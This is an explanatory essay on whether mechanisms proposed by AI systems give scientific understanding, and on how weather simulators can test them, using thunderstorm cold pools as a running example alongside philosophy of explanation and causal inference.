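# Do AI-Proposed Causal Mechanisms Give Scientific Understanding, and Can Physical Simulation Check Them?

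## How do a forecast, a causal claim and a mechanism differ?

Prediction and explanation are two of the main aims of science. A prediction states what will happen or what an instrument will show, while an explanation states why, usually by naming the causes and the process that links them to the result. The two often go together, but people have long made predictions without being able to explain them. Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses from intervals they found in their records, with no physical account of what an eclipse is.

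AI has made this distinction matter more in practice. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data, now forecast the weather about as well as weather services' physics-based models, and sometimes better. Other AI systems propose causes for what the atmosphere does, and a few test their own proposals by running a physics-based model. These systems propose mechanisms. A mechanism is the parts and processes of a system, and the causal links between them, that together produce a phenomenon. A proposed mechanism is a larger claim than a forecast and needs different evidence.

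### Four claims about a pool of cold air

When rain falls out of a thunderstorm into drier air, some of it evaporates, which takes heat from the air. The chilled air is denser than its surroundings, so it sinks to the ground and spreads outwards. Meteorologists call this spreading air a cold pool and its windy leading edge the gust front. Kirsch, Ament and Hohenegger identified 489 cold pools in 14 summers of readings from a weather mast in Hamburg (*Convective Cold Pools in Long-Term Boundary Layer Mast Observations*). The median event lowered the temperature near the ground by 3.3 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius), and the strongest by 10.8 K.

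The simplest claim about such a pool is a forecast: *when this storm passes the mast this afternoon, the temperature will fall by about three degrees.* People can plan around that, but they cannot use it to work out what would happen if the air were damper or the rain lighter, because it covers only the conditions that will actually occur. *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) presents StormCast, a neural network that imitates a high-resolution weather model, and checks whether gust fronts appear in its output. A gust front between Illinois and Indiana is clearly visible in both the output and the target data. This does not show whether anything inside the network corresponds to evaporating rain.

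A correlation describes a pattern across many afternoons: *the drier the air before the rain, the larger the temperature drop.* Kirsch and colleagues measured dryness as the saturation deficit, the amount of extra water vapour the air could hold. Its correlation with the temperature change was −0.71, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The amount of rain had a weaker correlation with the temperature change, −0.35, contrary to the usual expectation that the heaviest rain leaves the coldest air. A forecaster who knows that the air is dry today can use the first correlation to estimate the likely drop. But it does not show what would happen if something moistened the air, because the deficit is larger on warm days, and warm days may differ from cool ones in other ways that affect the drop, such as how much cold air the storm drags down from higher up.

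At the mast, air pressure began to rise about fifteen minutes before the temperature began to fall, so rising pressure is a useful warning of cooling. But raising the pressure would not cool the air, because compression warms air. The advancing mass of cold air causes both the rise in pressure and the fall in temperature.

A claim about an intervention describes what would happen if someone changed one factor from outside the system, for example, *if less of the rain evaporated, the cold pool would be smaller.* Nobody can stop rain from evaporating under a real storm, but a researcher can do it in a computer simulation by changing one number. *How weakened cold pools open for convective self-aggregation* (Nissen and Haerter, 2019) describes five simulations of a patch of stormy atmosphere 96 km on a side, identical except that rain evaporated at 100, 60, 20, 10 or 0 per cent of its normal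 rate. At the full rate, cold pools typically grew to a radius of about 11 km within a few hours. The radii shrank as evaporation fell, and at zero no cold pool spread at all. Someone could use these runs to answer "what if the rain evaporated half as much?", at least for the simulated atmosphere, without knowing how evaporation makes a cold pool.

A mechanism fills in that missing part. In a widely used philosophical account, *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to an end condition. In the cold pool, the entities are raindrops, water vapour and parcels of air, and the activities are falling, evaporating, cooling, sinking and spreading. Their organisation matters too, because the rain evaporates only if it falls through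 unsaturated air. The paper also observes that every such description stops at some level of detail. A meteorologist, for example, takes the heat of evaporation as given and leaves the bonds between water molecules to chemists. The paper calls an account with missing steps in the middle a sketch.

The cooling step can be put into numbers. If evaporation adds Δr kilograms of vapour to each kilogram of dry air, the temperature changes by roughly

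ΔT ≈ −(L / c) Δr,

where L is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water and c the heat needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree. With the usual values, a gram of evaporated water cools a kilogram of air by about 2.5 K. Kirsch and colleagues took the temperature and humidity before each event, let water evaporate in small steps until the air reached the highest humidity that the mast recorded afterwards, and compared the computed cooling with the real one. The calculation accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in cold-pool strength. Among the fifth of events with the least sign of air descending from higher up, it accounted for 92 per cent. This is good support for the evaporation step, although the calculation borrows a measurement from after the event and so is no forecast. It also shows where the simple mechanism runs out: when strong downdraughts bring in cold air from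 aloft, evaporation near the ground is only part of the story.

Someone who knows the mechanism can answer what-if questions about each of its steps, including questions about conditions nobody has recorded. For example, if the air under the cloud were already saturated, even a cloudburst would cool it very little by evaporation.

Two mechanisms can also support the same forecast and the same causal claim. New thunderstorms often form at the edge of a cold pool, and *Mechanisms for convection triggering by cold pools* (2015) compares two ways this could happen. The gust front may force warm air upwards, or water vapour that has gathered along the edge may make the air there so buoyant that a slight lift is enough. In either case, a forecaster should look for new storms along the edge, and those storms should disappear if the cold pool does. But if the edge were no moister than the air around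 it, only the first mechanism could still trigger storms. Observations have not made it easy to tell which mechanism triggers them. Simulated cold pools usually have a moist ring around them, but Kirsch and colleagues could not clearly find one at Hamburg.

### Pearl's three levels and Woodward's causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalizes these differences in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), which sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

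Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. It is typically written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x, and it covers both the forecast and the correlation. Intervention concerns what follows when someone sets a factor to a value instead of just observing it, which Pearl writes as P(y | do(x)). At the Hamburg mast, P(cooling | pressure rises) is high, but P(cooling | do(raise the pressure)) is not. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, if rain evaporated this afternoon and the temperature fell by five degrees, how far would it have fallen if no rain had evaporated? Counterfactuals are written P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′.

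A model that gives correct counterfactuals also gives the effects of interventions, and one can recover the associations from those effects, but a lower level does not determine a higher one. Pearl argues that a shop's sales records, however many it has, cannot by themselves show what would happen if it doubled its prices, because past price rises happened under different market conditions.

Data on associations can still yield the effect of an intervention if the analyst adds causal assumptions. Suppose that warmth were the only thing affecting both the dryness of the air (X) and the temperature drop (Y). One could then look at the relation separately on warm and cool days (Z) and weight each result by how common such days are:

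P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summed over the values z.

The numbers on the right come from the mast. The assumption that warmth is the only common cause comes from the analyst, and Pearl points out that for a diagram of this shape, no amount of the same data can confirm or refute it. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. "Almost always" here means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero among possible causal models.

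Bareinboim and colleagues represent a mechanism as a set of assignments, one per variable, of the form v ← f(direct causes, background factors). The arrow means that the right-hand side determines the left and not the other way round, which an ordinary equation does not express. Intervening on a variable means replacing its assignment with a fixed value. To answer a counterfactual, one infers the background factors from what actually happened, makes the replacement, and computes again. Bareinboim and colleagues add that where the mechanisms are known, as may be possible in Newtonian physics, scientists can answer causal questions by simulating them. The case for testing hypotheses in a simulator rests on this, but the answers are only as good as the mechanisms in the program.

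The philosopher James Woodward based an account of causation on the same idea. In *Making Things Happen* (2003) he holds, roughly, that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, under at least some background conditions. Humans need not be able to carry out the intervention, so the Moon can cause the tides. But the intervention must change Y only through X, and must not coincide with some other cause of Y. On this account, a relation counts as causal only if it holds under some range of interventions, and an explanation is better the more what-if questions it lets people answer. Woodward's test doesn't require knowing the steps between X and Y, which are central to Machamer, Darden and Craver's account.

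### What a simulator computes

A physics simulator is a program that uses physical equations to compute how a system changes over time. A weather simulator divides the atmosphere into boxes, stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity of each, uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate these values a moment later, and repeats. Boxes a kilometre or two wide are far too large to capture individual raindrops, so the simulator uses parameterizations, which are simplified formulas that approximate processes too small or too complex to compute. One such formula uses the average conditions in a box to estimate how much of the rain there evaporates.

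To test a causal claim, researchers compare a control run with a perturbed run, two simulations that are meant to differ only in the factor under test. Maybee, Bassford and colleagues (2025), in *How sensitive are Sahelian Mesoscale Convective Systems to cold pool suppression?*, tested whether cold pools keep the region's large storm clusters going, as many accounts of such storms hold. They simulated 40 days of weather over North Africa on a 2.2 km grid, once normally and once with rain evaporation switched off. Without evaporation, the large organised cold pools vanished, but storm clusters still formed in similar numbers and travelled on through the night. In both runs, about 15 per cent of the clusters lasted ten hours or more.

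That result counts against the idea that the clusters depend on their cold pools, but the intervention changed more than the cold pools. Switching off rain evaporation everywhere for 40 days also left much of the region 0.5 to 2 K warmer near the ground, with moister and less stable air that favours storms. It weakened the African Easterly Jet, the band of wind a few kilometres up that steers the storms. They moved more slowly, which Maybee and colleagues attribute mainly to the weaker jet. By Woodward's standard, the experiment was a clean intervention on rain evaporation but not on cold pools. This is a general problem with the method. Fu (2025), in *How do cold pools influence the size of tropical cyclone embryos?*, calls the method widely used and notes that it also shifts the simulated climate, even though Fu altered evaporation only in the lowest 500 metres.

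The grid can affect the results. In Nissen and Haerter's control run, new rain cells rarely formed within about 6 km of an earlier one for some hours. When they repeated the run with grid boxes of 1, 2 and 4 km, that distance grew. Real air isn't divided into boxes, so some of the distance must come from the program.

A modeller can rerun a simulation of the same afternoon with evaporation turned off, which comes close to a counterfactual about one particular storm. This is impossible outside a simulation. Pearl remarks, for example, that nobody can rerun a drug trial on the same patients without the drug. The comparison works only for a short time, because small differences between the two runs grow until they no longer contain the same storms, so Maybee and colleagues chose the first day for their side-by-side picture of a single storm.

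Many mechanisms in the atmosphere contain a feedback, a loop in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. Rain makes a cold pool, the gust front lifts warm air, and a new storm forms and brings more rain, so this loop strengthens itself. Maybee and colleagues also describe a weakening loop, in which cold air flowing out of storms over the Sahel opposes the converging winds near the ground that sustain the storms. With both loops present, one cannot tell the sign of the overall effect from a diagram.

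### What different AI systems put out

AI systems for science differ in which of these claims they produce. Networks that forecast the weather, such as Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, compute later states of the atmosphere from its present state. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TianJi*, describe them as statistical fitting that leaves out physical mechanisms. By Pearl's argument, a system that only optimises some property of its data stays at the level of association, however refined the property. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given network has nonetheless learned something of the mechanism. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that valuable predictions do not make a predictive model an AI scientist. People chose its problem, data and measure of success.

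King traces programs that find equations in data to BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others described in 1987. BACON searched tables of measurements for ratios and products that stayed constant, and it rediscovered the forms of several known laws. Its descendants are known as symbolic regression. They produce a formula that a person can read and check, which is an advantage over a network's millions of numerical weights. But a formula that relates dryness to cooling works equally well in both directions, so it does not show which causes the other. Pearl notes that until a few decades ago scientists could not write an equation stating that mud does not cause rain.

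Agents that analyse existing data can handle a wider range of tasks. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, so that it can plan a task, write code, run it and act on the result. *EarthLink* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for climate research that turns a question in ordinary language into an analysis plan, code, charts and a written interpretation. Five climate scientists scored it on 36 tasks and rated 16 of the results practically useful. It ran on the language models GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so the score is weak evidence of what current models could do. Guo and colleagues warn in particular that code can run without error and still give a plausible but wrong answer, a risk that is less likely to become outdated than the score.

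Such an agent can go beyond associations. EarthLink used archived runs in which modellers had abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide to estimate how strongly climate models warm. Those runs are interventions, but the agent can use only interventions that somebody has already made. ClimAgent (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) still mainly analyses data, but some of its 150 tools are simulation algorithms, and its test problems include causal inference. It also works with 30 databases.

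Agents that run a simulator can carry out the interventions they need. TianJi does this with WRF, a widely used weather model. *TianJi-Environ* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to air pollution with WRF-Chem, a version that also computes chemistry. The system breaks a hypothesis into a chain of links, sets up control and perturbed runs, and records before each run which outcomes would count against the hypothesis. The same system produces the proposed mechanism, the simulations and the verdict. In a case of winter smog in China's Guanzhong Basin, it reported that the chain failed between a change in soot and the response of the particle pollution. It also reported that it lacked the diagnostics needed to check how soot heats the air at different heights.

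Atmospheric scientists have run experiments of this kind by hand for decades, using their own judgement at every step. When an AI system proposes the mechanism, picks the test and interprets the outcome, two questions need separate answers. The first is whether the proposed mechanism gives scientific understanding or only predicts. The second is what agreement between the mechanism and the simulator's output confirms about the real atmosphere.

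## When does an explanation amount to understanding, and whose understanding is it?

Philosophers of science disagree about what understanding adds to a correct prediction. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system proposes that a dry layer of air under summer storm clouds leads to more new storms, because more of the rain evaporates there, which strengthens the cold pool, and the cold pool's edge then lifts more warm air. Philosophers disagree about whether this proposal has to be true to give understanding, what people must be able to do with it, and whether the one who understands has to be a person.

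### Deriving the event from laws

Many later accounts react against the one that Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set out. They treat an explanation as an argument. Its premises are general laws (L) and statements of particular conditions (C), and its conclusion (E) describes the event:

C₁, …, Cₖ, L₁, …, Lᵣ ⊢ E

The sign ⊢ means that E follows logically from what comes before it. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube containing mercury and that the water is hot. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the conditions and laws imply that the glass will expand first and leave more room for the mercury, which then warms up and expands more than the glass did.

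Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The statement of what is being explained must follow from the premises, the derivation must need at least one general law, the premises must be testable by experiment or observation, and the premises must be true. They required truth rather than just strong evidence because otherwise an explanation could be correct one year and stop being correct the next, when new evidence went against it. They would say it had never been correct. By this standard, an AI-proposed mechanism that passes every available test is still only probably an explanation.

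Explanation and prediction have the same form on this account. They differ only in whether we already know that E happened when we put the premises together. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore hold that an explanation is not fully adequate unless we could have used it to predict E. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" falls short, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

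Suchting (1967) splits this symmetry into the claim that adequate explanations could serve as predictions and the claim that adequate predictive arguments could serve as explanations. The standard counterexample to the second claim is a flagpole. When the Sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon, a 15-foot pole casts a 20-foot shadow, because the shadow's length is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the angle. The height explains the shadow's length. One can derive the height from the shadow just as validly by rearranging the formula, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 15 feet tall.

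The cold-pool formula has the same weakness, because one can derive the evaporation from the cooling even though the cooling does not explain the evaporation. Woodward's interventions show which way the causation runs, because cooling the air by some other means would not make more rain evaporate.

The claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction is also in doubt. The philosopher Michael Scriven's counterexample was paresis, a form of brain damage that only people with untreated syphilis develop. The infection explains why a patient has paresis, but most infected people never develop it, so nobody could have predicted the illness from the infection. Similarly, a storm mechanism might explain why a new storm formed at the edge of a cold pool even if nobody could have predicted where along the edge it would form.

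Hempel and Oppenheim would ask for a derivation of the new storms from the dry layer. A weather simulator comes close to giving one, although its parameterizations are approximations rather than true laws. A run can produce the new storms without anyone seeing why they follow, but Hempel would not have counted that against the explanation. According to *Technological Understanding* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025), he wrote in 1965 that words such as "comprehensible" concern the psychology of explanation and have no place in its logic. More recent philosophers have mostly held instead that understanding is an aim of science in its own right.

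### Grasping a correct explanation

The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, quotes his slogan, "No understanding without explanation", and discusses a common example of what grasping adds. A child hears from an adult that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child now knows why the house burned but does not understand why, because the child cannot explain how faulty wiring starts a fire.

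Wei expresses the difference in a formal logic. Someone who knows why something happened has an explanation of it, t₁. To reach the ordinary level of understanding, they also need a higher-order explanation, t₂, of why t₁ explains it. For the cold pool, t₁ might be "rain evaporated" and t₂ "evaporation takes heat from the air". Someone with only t₁ could repeat the explanation but not say whether it would hold in damper air.

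Kareem Khalifa, another philosopher, places understanding on a scale that runs from minimal through everyday and scientific to ideal. People move up the scale by grasping more of the correct explanations and the links between them, and by having better grounds for accepting those explanations, above all from comparing them with rivals. A researcher who has only read the AI system's report about dry air would be near the bottom, even if the report is right. The researcher would be higher up after also checking whether moisture at the edge of the cold pool, rather than lifting, triggers the storms.

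On these accounts, the proposal has to be true, at least about the causes that matter, and somebody has to grasp it. If grasping is a conscious experience, nobody knows how to check for it in a machine, and even colleagues can only check for it in each other indirectly. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, argue that grasping is not a reasonable condition for ideal understanding. A less drastic response is to treat grasping as an ability that others can observe.

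### Seeing the consequences without calculating them

Henk de Regt takes this second course. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation that fits the evidence, does not contradict itself, and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in outline without exact calculation. De Regt treats this test as sufficient but allows for others.

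A meteorologist who knows that evaporation cools air and that cold air sinks can see at once that a drier layer should give a stronger cold pool, but she needs a computer to find out how much stronger. Her training matters as much as the theory does, because intelligibility is a match between a theory and the skills of the people who use it. De Jong and De Haro point out that different communities can meet this criterion to different degrees while the criterion itself stays the same, so intelligibility is not a matter of taste. They also report an objection from the philosopher Mieke Boon, who would define intelligibility more broadly, as the ability to reason with a theory to solve relevant problems.

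On De Regt's account, a program can contain every step of a mechanism and still leave its users without understanding, if they have to rerun it each time they want to know what follows. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to batteries. If a machine discovered the best possible material for storing energy, chemists would gain no understanding unless they could use the principles behind it in other situations without computation. The dry-air proposal does well by this standard because it has three links in familiar physical terms. An account with two hundred interacting variables might be more accurate but give meteorologists less understanding.

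### Models that are partly false

For De Regt, an explanation must fit the evidence but need not be true. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), and Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), also hold that partly false models can give understanding. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) argue for this view in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. If understanding required truth, they argue, idealized models and theories that later turned out to be false could not provide it, and much of past and present science would have produced no understanding.

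Elgin holds that a falsehood can be harmless when its inaccuracy does not matter for the purpose at hand, and that it can highlight a feature that a complete description would obscure. Potochnik connects this to the limits of human minds, which cannot follow every cause at once. The evaporation calculation for the Hamburg cold pools is such a model, since it is useful even though it omits downdraughts.

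Strevens also accepts idealizations if they distort only factors that make no difference to the phenomenon, so the disagreement with him is narrower than it looks. It concerns falsehoods about the causes themselves. One AI system might leave downdraughts out of its account of how rain cools the air, while another might claim that the cooling happens because the drops are cold. Both accounts would lead a forecaster to expect cooling when it rains. But warming a gram of water by ten degrees takes only about 42 joules of heat from the air, while evaporating it takes about 2,500. The cold-drop account presents a minor cause as the main one, and anyone who relied on it would expect much the same cooling in saturated air as in dry air. Even a philosopher who tolerates false models therefore needs a way to tell harmless falsehoods from the others.

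### A test made of questions

Barman and colleagues, who include de Regt, propose to measure understanding by what a person or machine can do. Teachers judge students by their answers, not by inspecting their brains, and Barman and colleagues see no reason to treat machines differently. They say understanding requires three abilities, each tested by a different kind of question. What-questions test whether an agent has enough information about the phenomenon. Why-questions test whether it can produce consistent explanations that fit the evidence. What-if questions test whether it can infer how things would have been, or would be, under other conditions.

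Barman and colleagues keep all three kinds of question because understanding comes in degrees. Even if anyone who can answer the what-if questions can answer the rest, a test with only what-if questions would not detect partial understanding. An agent that explains well but reasons badly about changes would count as having no understanding at all.

A short test on cold pools could include two kinds of what-if questions: those that change one quantity within the model and those that introduce a change from outside it. Barman and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a weight on a spring, where one can ask what happens if the spring is stiffer or if it breaks.

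| Kind of question | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | How much does a typical cold pool lower the temperature at the Hamburg mast? | About 3.3 K |
| Why | Two storms drop equal amounts of rain. Why does the air cool more under one of them? | The air there was drier, so more rain evaporated, or the storm brought down more cold air from above |
| What if: one quantity changes | Two grams of water evaporate into each kilogram of air instead of one | The air cools by about 5 K instead of 2.5 K |
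| What if: one link fails | Equally cold rain falls through saturated air | Evaporation cools the air hardly at all |
| What if: another process takes over | Hail melts on the way down, and the meltwater does not evaporate | The air cools by only about 0.3 K for each gram that melts into a kilogram of air |
| What if: the surroundings change | The air near the ground is already colder than the air coming down | The descending air is not the denser of the two, so it does not spread along the ground |

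Someone who believed the cold-drop story could answer the first question correctly and the second plausibly, but would be wrong about saturated air.

The obvious objection is that a candidate could have memorised the answers, since textbooks contain most of them and language models are trained on textbooks. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a related failure. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that many of the right answers could be predicted from single words such as "not". When they changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT did little better than guessing. BERT is long out of date, but it is still true that a test score shows understanding only if there is no easier way to get it.

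Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes the idea of memorising precise by comparing lengths. Let L(D) be the length of a plain list of the data, L(H) the length of a rule, and L(D | H) the length of whatever one must still write down once the rule is given. The rule compresses the data if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A list of the Hamburg cold pools gets longer with every storm, while the evaporation rule stays the same length. A system that has only stored the list will do badly on next summer's storms. Freeborn adds that compression alone is not enough, because a shortcut like BERT's also compresses the data. The rule has to capture something that stays true in new samples and under relevant changes.

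Examiners can therefore ask questions whose answers no text contains. For example, they could ask how much a gram of rain would cool a kilogram of air by evaporating if the rain were a liquid that needed half as much heat as water to evaporate. The answer is about 1.25 K, and a candidate that can only recall sentences about rain could not give it. Barman and colleagues recommend unusual contrasts in the why-questions for the same reason, and they want examiners to keep answers off the internet and to repeat the test.

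An AI agent with a simulator poses a different problem because it can answer each question by running the program, without remembering anything. Barman and colleagues let candidates look up facts in databases, and they want their test to cover people who work with models. A candidate with a weather model might then answer every what-if question without anticipating any of the answers, which on de Regt's criterion is calculation without intelligibility. To test for understanding, an examiner should ask the candidate to predict the direction of the effect, and explain why, before running anything.

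For a new mechanism, there are no established answers to check an AI system's replies against. Barman and colleagues suggest collecting what-if questions that nobody can yet answer, recording the system's replies, and scoring them once research has settled the matter. For a claim about storms, that could take years of observations. A simulator gives provisional answers much sooner, but they will be wrong if the simulator is wrong.

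### Instrument, muse or agent

Even if the dry-air proposal passes all these tests, it remains open whether the AI system, its users or both have understood anything. Krenn and colleagues distinguish three roles that a computer can play. As a microscope, it shows people what they cannot observe. For example, simulations of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein revealed new functions of the sugar molecules attached to it, and biologists then applied that insight elsewhere without repeating the simulations. As a muse, it produces something surprising, which people then explain. For example, a computer search for crystal structures of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where chemists had expected ordinary NH₃. The chemists recognised this as spontaneous ionization, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry.

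In both roles the understanding is human. In the third role, the machine is an agent that understands for itself. Krenn and colleagues asked dozens of scientists and searched the literature, and in 2022 they found no example of such an agent. They propose that a machine understands a theory if it can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context, or if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. In their test, a machine teaches a human student, and a referee questions both. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of the machine's explanations from the student's, the machine counts as having understood.

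Barman and colleagues find faults in this test. A good teacher could fail because the student is poor, and a teacher and student who are equally wrong would pass. Barman and colleagues would test the teacher separately, and test the student before and after the lessons with different questions, so that the student's improvement measures what the teacher passed on.

An agent that runs a weather model can fill more than one of these roles, since its simulations serve as a microscope and its hypotheses as a muse. Whether it is also an agent of understanding depends on abilities that cannot be established from a correct hypothesis alone.

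### Accounts that allow machines to understand

Freeborn offers a deliberately undemanding account of understanding that machines can satisfy and that requires neither consciousness nor words. A system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of part of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, principles connect the model's terms to the target, and the system can use the model to derive the property. In a weather network, a connecting principle might link a number inside the network to the temperature at a certain place.

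Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, which Freeborn illustrates with the planets. Tycho Brahe had very accurate positions for Mars and could predict new ones by interpolating between them. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a law of force. Freeborn argues that neural networks often achieve some understanding, but calls it "fractured" because they tend to work with many locally reliable pieces, in variables that don't match the natural ones, and seldom unify the pieces under a few principles as Newton did.

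This account has limited bearing on AI-proposed mechanisms, because Freeborn leaves causal mechanisms aside and does not claim that the four criteria suffice for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding. A network could meet the criteria in the case of the temperature drop under a storm and still be unable to predict what would happen if the rain stopped evaporating.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, also allow that AI systems understand, but they doubt that one can ask whether a language model as a whole understands. They compare such a model to a jury whose members change every morning and leave notes for the next panel. Some jurors are experts and others go by a witness's manner. The jury gives one verdict, although no juror grasped the whole case. Similarly, research on the inner workings of language models has found that many parallel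 processes of uneven quality contribute to a single answer. Queloz and Beckmann therefore tie understanding to sound internal processes that the model uses reliably and in the right cases, and that control its answer. They reject the word "fractured" for such models because overlapping processes can make a system more robust.

Their view undermines an inference that works fairly well for people. A colleague who explains cold pools clearly will probably predict them sensibly too, because both abilities usually come from the same knowledge. In a language model, different processes may produce the explanation and the prediction, so a fluent account of the dry layer is weak evidence that the model will design the right experiment or read its results correctly. Each ability needs its own test. A high average score does not remove the difficulty. Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who consults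 a model about an unusual case. The model's record on similar cases would help her, but which cases are similar depends on the causes of the disease, which she is trying to find out.

### Does science need humans to understand?

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of research, so that their argument will still hold as AI improves. They nevertheless maintain that one indispensable aim of science is durable collective human understanding. By this they mean a grasp of how and why the world works that members of a community hold between them and pass on to newcomers. It shows in their ability to explain, predict and contest claims.

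Heidari and Mohseni divide this understanding into comprehension, critical assessment and the retention of skills. Atmospheric scientists could easily comprehend the dry-air proposal, but to assess it critically they would have to know the evaporation formulas well enough to notice a misleading simulation. Retaining their skills would mean still being able to plan and run such experiments without the AI system. Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to damage critical assessment and skills sooner than comprehension, and they cite an experiment in which people who learned a programming library with AI help later understood it less well. In mathematics, comprehension can fail too. In October 2026 OpenAI released many results with proofs that a computer can check. Such a check establishes that a theorem holds but doesn't explain why.

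Heidari and Mohseni answer five objections, some more convincingly than others. One objection is that if AI alone could cure a disease years sooner, people would die because we insisted on human-led research. They reply that society can use a treatment before anyone understands it, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. They admit that extreme urgency can justify putting speed first, and that work on understanding takes resources from new discoveries. The reply is convincing for medicine because a clinical trial tests the treatment on patients, whatever the mechanism. The case for using a storm mechanism before understanding it is much weaker if the mechanism has only passed tests in a simulator.

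Another objection is that scientists have always depended on experts whose work they could not follow. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in those cases somebody in the community did understand the work, and colleagues could question that person and hold them to account. People can also question an AI system, so this answer must depend on accountability and on whether any human understands the reply. If meteorologists can follow and check a mechanism, it hardly matters that a machine proposed it first, so the answer is strong only for mechanisms that nobody can follow and check.

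A related objection is that science loses understanding all the time, since few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in the past the understanding usually passed to other people, and that people still judged what the tools produced. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked more cases than anyone could survey, humans had designed the strategy and could understand the program. An AI system, however, can take over the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would expose its errors. Their reading of history is plausible, though they support it with examples rather than measurements. It fits weather models well, since hardly anyone knows all the parameterizations in a model, but each parameterization has human specialists.

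The most important objection here is that AI systems could join the scientific community, so that their understanding would count as part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni reply that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when humans hold it. This is partly true by definition, because their stated aim already specifies human ends. They also argue, independently of that definition, that people who don't understand a claim can't tell when it fails, and so lose control over what they do with it. They concede that this reason would weigh less if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and pursued human aims. They would still have two other reasons, that understanding is valuable in itself and that a society can govern its affairs only if it can contest the claims it acts on.

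None of this shows that a machine cannot understand. Freeborn asks whether a system has a certain kind of internal model, while Heidari and Mohseni ask whose understanding fulfils the purpose of science. An AI system might understand why the dry layer leads to new storms before any meteorologist does, but meteorologists would still need to understand it themselves.

The remaining objection is that an AI with perfect knowledge of human values could choose research questions better than people do. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to cancelling an election because someone can predict the winner. The result would lack the authority that voting gives it. This is a good argument about who should decide which storms to study, but it is irrelevant to whether a mechanism explains them.

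### Understanding for a purpose

Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), an astronomer and two philosophers, take a more relaxed view of AI as a tool. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, they describe understanding as a practical skill, held in degrees, of using one's knowledge, tools and standards to reach scientific aims reliably. On their account, scientists must also be able to describe a system so that others can reconstruct the description in their own minds. They recall that two decades ago some astronomers did not count heavy use of simulations as real theory. The field now accepts simulations, within known limits and with continued checks against observations. Ting and colleagues expect that opaque AI models could win acceptance in the same way.

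The comparison between AI models and simulations supports AI as an aid to human understanding, but it is limited because people wrote the equations in a simulator and can inspect them, whereas nobody wrote the weights of a neural network. Scientists also took years of checking to accept simulations, and AI models have yet to go through that in most fields.

If understanding depends on purpose, so do the right what-if questions. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, observe that a taxi driver can understand a car well enough to drive it but not to repair it. A forecaster who uses the dry-air proposal needs to know what happens when the layer is damper than usual. A scientist who wants to test it in a simulator must also know what happens when the program makes the drops too small, so that they evaporate too fast. The forecaster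 may understand enough to issue warnings but still have no grounds for vouching for the mechanism.

### Why it is not enough to feel that one understands

People often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. Hempel and Oppenheim warned against this. Biologists who explained life by a "vital force" offered a familiar-sounding idea with no laws and no way to test it. Hempel and Oppenheim also report an example from the sociologist Edgar Zilsel, in which one can easily "understand" that the people of a heavily bombed town lost heart, and just as easily that they became defiant. The same mistake is easy to make about storms. It sounds right that cold air under a storm lifts warm air and keeps the storm going, and equally right that the cold air cuts the storm off from its supply of warmth, so sounding right is not evidence for either outcome.

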